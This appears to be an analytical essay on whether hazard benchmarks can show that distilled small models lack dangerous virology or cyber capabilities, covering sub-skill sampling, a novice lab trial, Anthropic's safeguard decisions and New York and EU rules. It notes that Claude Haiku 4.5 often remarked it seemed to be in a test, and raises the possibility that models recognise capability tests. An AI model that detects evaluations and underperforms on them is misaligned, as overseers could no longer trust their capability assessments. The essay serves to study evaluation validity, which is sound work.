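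A hazard benchmark should predict how much practical help a model could give an attacker. If evaluators validate the benchmark on models trained in the ordinary way, the result may not hold for distilled students, because distillation can separate skills that usually go together. In He and colleagues' study, students' multiple-choice scores rose while their open recall fell slightly behind.

Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that 5% of ordinary models with the broad capability get a clean result on the benchmark, as do 40% of distilled students with it and 90% of models without it. The company initially thinks its student has a 20% chance of having the capability. A clean result lowers this to 1.4% if the company uses the figure for ordinary models, but only to 10% if it uses the figure for distilled students.

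Skills go together in ordinary models partly because they all improve with size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, analysed a large collection of scores from a public leaderboard. Kearns fitted a latent factor model, which psychologists often use to look for a few underlying abilities that explain people's scores on many tests. When applied to AI systems, the dominant ability it identified appeared to be little more than a proxy for the number of parameters. A revised model that treats size separately fitted the data better, and it predicted results on benchmarks it had not been fitted to more accurately than a method based on scaling laws.

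If a virology quiz and practical troubleshooting are correlated mainly because larger models do better at both, we can't assume the correlation will hold when a developer changes the training but not the size. VibeThinker-3B outperformed the slightly larger Qwen3.5-4B in competition mathematics but did worse on science questions. Kearns studied general reasoning tasks, so applying the result to hazard tests is an inference, but the result still gives evaluators a reason to recheck the correlation among distilled models.

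### Five sub-skills out of fifty

Even a benchmark made up entirely of good questions may cover too little of the field. Suppose that competence in virology consists of 50 equally important sub-skills and that distillation has left the student with 5 of them. Evaluators choose 10 sub-skills at random and test those thoroughly. The probability that they miss all 5 that the student kept is

$$\frac{\binom{45}{10}}{\binom{50}{10}} = \frac{40 \times 39 \times 38 \times 37 \times 36}{50 \times 49 \times 48 \times 47 \times 46} \approx 0.31$$

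The evaluators would therefore have a 31% chance of finding no sign of the capability in a student that had kept a tenth of the field. Asking a thousand questions on each of the same 10 sub-skills would reduce the error that comes from too few trials, but it would not change the chance of having picked only sub-skills the student had lost.

Testing more sub-skills does help, as the next table shows. It gives the probability that a random choice misses everything the student kept.

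| Sub-skills tested, of 50 | Student kept 1 | Student kept 2 | Student kept 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 64% | 31% |
| 20 | 60% | 36% | 7% |
| 30 | 40% | 16% | 0.7% |
| 40 | 20% | 4% | 0.01% |

A student model with only 5 of the 50 sub-skills doesn't have the broad capability. But one of those 5 may be the one a particular user lacks, and a developer would be wrong to claim that the student has no virology knowledge.

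Evaluators can also overlook a surviving sub-skill that they tested. There is a 43% chance that exactly one of the 5 surviving sub-skills is among the 10 tested. If the questions have four options, and the student answers everything correctly in that sub-skill and guesses in the other nine, it averages 32.5%. Someone who saw only the average might think the student was a little better than chance at everything, but a separate score for each sub-skill would show one perfect result.

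This is one of the recommendations in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The review concerns construct validity, a term from psychology for how well a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. Psychologists need the idea because nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly, and the same is true of competence in virology.

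Construct validity has several parts. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects of the subject, as the example of the 50 sub-skills illustrates. It has predictive validity if its scores predict performance elsewhere, as a good surrogate endpoint does. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same thing. Beam's uneven results suggest that biology benchmarks may have weak convergent validity, or that they measure different things.

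Bean and colleagues report that about 61% of the benchmarks they reviewed measured something with several components, such as acting as an agent. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers benchmarks of many kinds published up to 2024, so newer hazard tests may do better.

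My example of the 50 sub-skills also assumes that evaluators choose at random, which is unusual. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks in the review used random sampling for any of their questions, while 27.0% relied at least partly on material that was easy to get. Writers of hazard benchmarks also leave out the most sensitive topics on purpose. If all 5 surviving sub-skills are among those topics, the evaluators will miss them every time.

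A reasonable objection to the example is that sub-skills depend on one another, so a real student is unlikely to keep 5 of them intact while losing the other 45 completely. If they weaken together, a sample of 10 may be enough. Li and colleagues similarly found that unlearning hazardous biology also removed much of a model's knowledge of introductory virology. Distillation might have the same effect, but the outcome probably depends on what text the teacher writes. A flagship model that a company uses mainly as a clinical assistant could easily teach its student little virology beyond what doctors ask about.

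### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Even a broad written test may fail to predict how much a model helps people with practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on this question. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks, such as growing cells, that together model a procedure for producing a virus.

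The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers. The researchers chose them partly because they scored highly on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test.

Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The people with language models did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. They also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

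So few people completed the sequence that the trial had little statistical power. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the language-model group to complete it. They calculate that, at the completion rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that language models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

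Other results suggest that practical work is harder to help with than writing. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. Reflection AI gave 20 novices five hours to plan a virology project using either Beam or another model, Kimi K3. Both models answered about half of the text-only virology questions correctly, yet 17 of the 20 plans scored zero. The trial had no group without a model, so it can't show how much either model helped.

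Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. One is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. The other is that participants may have used the models badly. For example, 40% of those with access to language models never uploaded an image, although much of the work involved judging by eye whether cells were healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

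### Why the trial doesn't validate low scores

The trial didn't test whether a student with low scores is harmless, because no group used a low-scoring model. Models that beat experts on virology questions gave novices very little help, so a student that fails the same questions may well give even less.

The trial suggests that a high score often does not translate into practical help. The company needs to know whether a low score means that the model can't provide practical help. A benchmark could be a poor guide when scores are high but a good one when they are low, which is what Li and colleagues expect of WMDP. It could also be a poor guide in both cases.

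The details of the trial give some reason to worry about the second possibility. The models helped people get started and gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they did badly at choosing the right DNA fragments and reagents for another task. Giving clear instructions for a routine procedure probably takes much less knowledge than answering the hardest virology questions, and a small student model with a search tool might manage it. If so, a student with low scores could also give novices some of the help they got from the best models.

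If the results reassure us about the student, it's because even the best models of mid-2025 added little, not because of the student's own score. That reassurance would weaken if newer models proved more helpful, since a developer can distil a newer and better teacher into a student of the same size.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a shortcut that has a similar weakness. Trials with people take months, so they suggest using past trials to fit an equation that predicts a new model's effect from its benchmark scores:

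$$U \sim \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n$$

Here $U$ is people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it, and each $B$ is a benchmark score. In the laboratory trial, $U$ for the core sequence was 5.2 divided by 6.6, or about 0.79. The equation treats the benchmarks as surrogate endpoints. If researchers fit it to trials of large, high-scoring models and then apply it to a small distilled student, they are extrapolating to a kind of model that was not in the data.

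### Tests that would support a broader claim

To claim that its student lacks competence in virology, and not just that it scored 27% on one test, the company would first need help from virologists. Before anyone sees the results, they would need to list the sub-skills that make up the capability and say which ones are essential to a particular kind of user. Nobody can tell how much of the field the tests cover without the list, or which failures matter without a stated user.

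The evaluators would then test every sub-skill on the list or, if that is too expensive, a large random sample, and publish a score for each. They should include the sensitive sub-skills that public benchmarks leave out. A company may not be able to write such questions safely, but a government institute could keep a private set, much as Li and colleagues kept their 122 questions, and report only the scores.

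Evaluators should test the student on each sub-skill with multiple-choice questions, open questions and practical problems involving documents and tools, because these formats can give very different results. They would also need harmless questions in the same formats. If the student fails those too, its low score on virology may reflect trouble with the format. Elicitation would have to include written reasoning and some fine-tuning, for the reasons sceptics give.

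Next, the company would have to check the benchmark on distilled students. It could train a few dozen students with different teachers, starting weights and training texts, using a harmless field such as plant disease. It would then give each student the narrow benchmark and a much longer practical task, and see whether the students that failed the benchmark also failed the task. If they did, this would validate the benchmark as a surrogate for students of this kind, at least in a neighbouring field.

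Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a safe stand-in task should predict performance on similar tasks with an $R^2$ above 0.25, explaining more than a quarter of the variation. That threshold seems too lenient for a claim of absence. The company needs to know how often a student with a low score does well on the practical task, and the overall correlation can meet the threshold even if a few such students do. If 20 low-scoring students all failed the practical task, the company could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 14% of such students would succeed.

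The last part is a trial with people, because even a long practical task done by the student alone doesn't show how much it helps someone. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The company should add a group that uses a high-scoring model. If that group outperformed people with only the internet and the group with the student did not, the company would have good evidence that the student lacks something important. If neither group did better, the tasks may have been too hard for any model's help to show.

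The company also couldn't just report that it found no significant difference, since a small trial will often miss a real one. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would be worrying and then try to show that the true effect is smaller. This can take many people. If only 6.6% of participants succeed without a model, as in the laboratory trial, the company would need roughly 360 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate, even if the student gave no help. It could use fewer people if it chose easier tasks or counted the steps that people complete, as Hong and colleagues did.

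## How developers and lawmakers treat smaller and distilled models

Developers won't run a trial with hundreds of people for every small model. Whether or not the model is distilled, they either test it and relax the safeguards if it scores low enough, or presume that it shares a larger relative's dangerous capabilities and give it the same safeguards. In October 2025, Anthropic tested a small Claude model and relaxed its safeguards. A year later, the company presumed that the model's successor had dangerous capabilities. Anthropic doesn't describe these models as distilled, though its training data for the newer ones includes synthetic data from other models.

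### Clearing Claude Haiku 4.5

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which got stricter as models became more capable. It first used ASL-3 in May 2025. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*, that level was for systems that could substantially help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wanted to confirm that it could release Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model, under the less strict ASL-2.

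Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 describes a light evaluation that used only automated tests, with no human trials or expert red-teaming. The company gave low priority to tests on which models already scored near the maximum. It also left out the pre-release testing that government partners had done on earlier models, because it didn't consider Haiku 4.5 a frontier model. However, it tested several versions of the model, including "helpful-only" ones without the usual training to refuse, and reported results for the version that scored highest on most tests.

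For biology, the main comparison was with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2 five months earlier. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| SeqQA (biological sequences) | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloning Scenarios | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| FigQA (reading figures) | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.32 | 0.36 |
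| Long-Form Virology Task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Long-Form Virology Task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

Another test concerned evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Haiku 4.5 got the maximum score on three of the five criteria, as Sonnet 4 had, and 0.94 and 0.5 on the other two. As a precaution, Anthropic also ran its tests for the next level, ASL-4, and Haiku 4.5 scored below Sonnet 4 on all of them. Anthropic concluded that the ASL-3 biology results, "taken in aggregate", were "sufficient to rule out the necessity of applying ASL-3 safeguards".

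That conclusion is about safeguards, and Anthropic did not claim that Haiku 4.5 lacks competence in virology. Such a claim would have been hard to defend, because the model scored 32% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while human experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions of a later version. But to justify the lighter safeguards, the company did need a middle-strength claim of absence: that a person with a basic technical background can't get substantial help from the model, even with as much effort as such a person could make.

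The long-form virology tasks leave some doubt about that claim. Each task has one part on designing a genetic sequence and one on designing a laboratory protocol. The overall scores match the product of the two parts, so a model that fails at either one scores low. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.87 on sequence design in Task 1 but only 0.19 in Task 2, which Anthropic took as a sign that it was not robustly capable at this. On protocol design it scored 0.88 and 0.87, slightly above Sonnet 4 on both tasks. Its Task 1 protocol score also beat the 0.85 of Claude Opus 4.1, a larger model under ASL-3. The low overall score on Task 2 is therefore reassuring only if an attacker would need the model for the sequence as well as the protocol.

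The card gives a numerical threshold only for autonomy. For the biology thresholds, Anthropic refers readers to the card for a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model reaches the ASL-3 autonomy checkpoint if it solves half of a set of hard software problems. Haiku 4.5 solved an average of 16.45 out of 45, or 36.6%, almost the same as Sonnet 4. If we treat these 45 problems as a random sample of such work, the standard error is up to 7 points and the 95% upper bound is about 48%, just under the threshold. The score also counts only single attempts, while a user can try again.

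For cyberattacks, Anthropic had no formal threshold and ran only some of its tests. Haiku 4.5 solved 15 of 32 capture-the-flag challenges, and Sonnet 4 solved 22. Here a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts, which better measures what a persistent user could get from it.

Anthropic also held back the full results of one group of tests on misbehaviour, such as blackmail. In the explanation quoted by Willison (2025), the company said that Haiku 4.5 often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so it didn't trust the results to represent real situations. Nothing suggests that the model deliberately did badly on the biology questions, but if it can recognise a staged blackmail scenario, it can probably recognise a capability test too.

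### Presuming that Claude Sonnet 5.5 is dangerous

By September 2026, Anthropic was judging models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns developing new ones. In its online model summaries, Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper complement to the flagship Claude Opus 5.5, as having CB-1 capabilities. It released the model with the protections it had used for Claude Opus 5, including automated filters designed to block requests for this kind of help.

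Anthropic tested Sonnet 5.5 anyway. On three automated tests related to CB-1, the model scored close to Opus 5.5 and at least as high as the previous Sonnet, which was consistent with the presumption. Anthropic treated Claude Haiku 5.5 the same way. CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO* gives that model's release date as 7 October. As with Haiku 4.5, the company used only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons. Haiku 5.5 scored below Opus 5 on all four tests related to CB-1, but this time Anthropic didn't use the lower scores to relax the protections.

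A developer that presumes a model has a capability doesn't have to claim that the capability is absent, only admit that it can't rule it out. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME in 2025 that the company put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 for this reason. He said the company wasn't sure that the model was risky but thought it was close enough to the threshold to prefer caution.

But Anthropic uses the same comparison with a larger model to conclude that Sonnet 5.5 doesn't reach the higher thresholds. It had found that Opus 5.5 doesn't reach CB-2 or the higher threshold for autonomy, and Sonnet 5.5 is less capable on most tests and scores slightly lower on the company's overall capability index (167.93 against 169.12). The conclusion that Sonnet 5.5 lacks these capabilities assumes that Opus 5.5 lacks them and that Sonnet 5.5 is not better in any way that matters.

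Judging weaker models by the best one is attractive because a developer can put its most expensive testing into a single model. Experts who red-teamed Opus 5.5 found that it struggled to produce new ideas and made scientific errors that non-experts didn't notice. If those weaknesses keep the best model below CB-2, a weaker model from the same company probably can't replace scarce experts either.

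But a model that is "less capable on most tests" may still do better on some. Haiku 5.5 outperformed Opus 5 and the more advanced Claude Mythos 5.1 on the part of one test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences, though Anthropic adds that Haiku 5.5 had trouble using those predictions to design new sequences. Anthropic had a stronger version of the argument on AI research for the earlier Claude Sonnet 5, because that model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. The exceptions could be larger with a distilled student. VibeThinker-3B scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro on competition mathematics despite its small size.

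A mistake about the strongest model also carries over to models judged against it. Anthropic used Opus 5 as its reference for the protections on Sonnet 5.5, but it had assessed Opus 5 by comparison too. It judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave Opus 5 the protections of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, thinks both kinds of inference make sense, but complains that models now get top scores on the autonomy tests, which leaves Anthropic relying on impressions. He also notes that Opus 5 looks slightly better than Mythos 5 at virology, and asks why Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then needs stricter biology filters than Opus 5.

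Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Anthropic based the strictness of Haiku 5.5's cybersecurity safeguards on measurements rather than presumption. With its safeguards off, the model exploited known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine to execute code of its choice in 4 of 410 runs. On a set of cyber challenges with several stages, Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% and Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%, while a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed only 3.3%. Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 stricter cyber safeguards than Haiku 4.5 but somewhat lighter ones than its other recent models.

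Four successes show that the capability is not absent. Its success rate is at most about 2.2%, with 95% confidence, if the runs were independent, though runs that share a flaw probably aren't. A gap between 3.3% and 67.6% is easier to act on than a gap of a few points on a virology test, and whether an exploit works is clear-cut. That may be why Anthropic relied on measurement here and not in biology.

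### What a mistake costs

If Anthropic was wrong to clear Haiku 4.5, people could get help with a biological weapon from a model without the filters meant to block it. The company could add filters later, because the weights are on its own servers, but it couldn't take back help people had already received.

If it was wrong to presume that Sonnet 5.5 is dangerous, the presumption harms biologists and doctors whose legitimate questions get blocked. Fable 5, a larger model, shows how great that harm can be. Anthropic launched it with broad biology filters that passed flagged requests to another model. After the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules, these hand-offs fell by about 85% in testing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, so most of the original ones were presumably unnecessary. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular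 design still go to Opus 5. Filters also take computation, which matters more for a cheap model such as Haiku 5.5, whose input costs as little as $0.10 per million tokens.

Kaur's decision rule can also be used to decide whether a model needs filters, rather than whether to delay its release. If leaving the filters off a dangerous model did 1,000 times as much harm as putting them on a harmless one, the rule would require filters even for the student with the most favourable history in the earlier table, which still had a 0.6% chance of being dangerous after a clean result on the strong test.

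### When the weights are open

A company that plans to publish its student's weights can't rely on this kind of presumption, because the filters run on the company's servers and aren't included with the weights. It has to show that the student lacks the capability or keep the weights private. That claim has to be stronger than the one Anthropic needed for Haiku 4.5, because people who download the student can fine-tune it, remove its refusals and connect it to a search tool.

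The published evidence on open distilled models varies widely. Google DeepMind gave a judgement without scores for Gemma 3, while Reflection AI published Beam's biology scores and its trial with novices. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 compares its distilled Qwen and Llama student models on mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. Those benchmarks are meant to show what the models can do, so they can't support a claim that a capability is absent. Neither can the similar scores that Qwen's developers publish for their own small models.

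DeepSeek couldn't fill this gap by testing R1 alone. Anthropic's argument from a stronger model holds only if the smaller model has no important capability that the larger one lacks, but DeepSeek's students began as Qwen and Llama models and may have knowledge that R1 doesn't. A developer in this position would have to evaluate the pretrained model as well as the teacher. It would also have to test the finished student, which could combine the pretrained model's knowledge with the teacher's reasoning habits to do something neither model could do alone. When Yu and colleagues trained a student on mathematics traces, its scores on general science questions also rose.

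### New York dropped its distillation clause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally treated some distilled models as "frontier models". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that a model qualified if its training took more than 10²⁶ computational operations and cost over $100 million, or if its developer produced it by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. A client alert on JD Supra describes knowledge distillation in this context as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with similar capabilities. A developer who could show that a distilled model lacked the larger model's capabilities might therefore have argued that the law didn't cover it.

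Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the distillation clause and brought the definition into line with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* identifies the amending bill as S8828. That bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. When the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, it will cover a distilled model only on the same terms as any other model.

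Few students will come close. A common estimate of training computation, for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

A 27-billion-parameter student trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 2% of the threshold. The old clause might not have covered it either. At $2 an hour for a chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second, training this student would cost about $2.3 million, which is under the $5 million floor unless the teacher's computation counts too.

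A student's starting weights may matter here, as they did in the relearning tests. The act counts the computation used for a model's original training and for any later modifications a developer makes. On a plain reading, if a company pruned a flagship model that was already over the threshold and repaired it by distillation, the result would still be a frontier model. For a student that started from random weights, only its own training would count. The act doesn't mention computation that a teacher uses to produce training data.

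The definition also determines who can be penalized for a false claim of absence. The New York State Senate bill forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, unless it made the statement in good faith and with reasonable grounds. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the 27% student is below the threshold, this rule doesn't apply when the company announces that the student lacks hazardous knowledge, although other laws might.

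New York's test is easy to apply and doesn't require anyone to claim that a capability is absent. However, it can exempt a small student model with a dangerous capability from the act's reporting duties. The old clause could have applied those duties to a student that had retained none of its teacher's dangerous capabilities.

### Europe's rule for similar models

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of New York's figure. One of the act's recitals also counts computation used to generate synthetic data, so running the teacher may bring a student into scope. Running a trillion-parameter teacher over those 10 trillion tokens would take roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the EU threshold even without the student's own training.

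A provider in scope that has signed the EU's code of practice can then use a comparison much like Anthropic's. The code's July 2025 text lets the provider treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The reference model must have been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the code came out. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible increases. The provider must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference in its design, uses or safeguards that would raise the risk. If the model qualifies, the provider can skip the independent external evaluation that the code otherwise requires.

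This requires claiming that the student has no dangerous capability that the reference model lacks. Haiku 4.5 would have been a borderline case with Sonnet 4 as the reference, because it scored nine points higher on reading figures and sixteen points higher on one of the virology tasks. Lightweight benchmarks are a risky basis for making this claim about a distilled student, because a quick multiple-choice test may miss reasoning that the student learned from its teacher. If the claim is wrong, the developer releases the student without the outside evaluation that might have caught the mistake.

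The rule is also less useful to a company that wants to publish its student's weights. If the flagship's risk was acceptable only because of filters on the company's servers, a student that anyone can download has different safeguards, so the company can't treat the two models as similar, however low the student scores.
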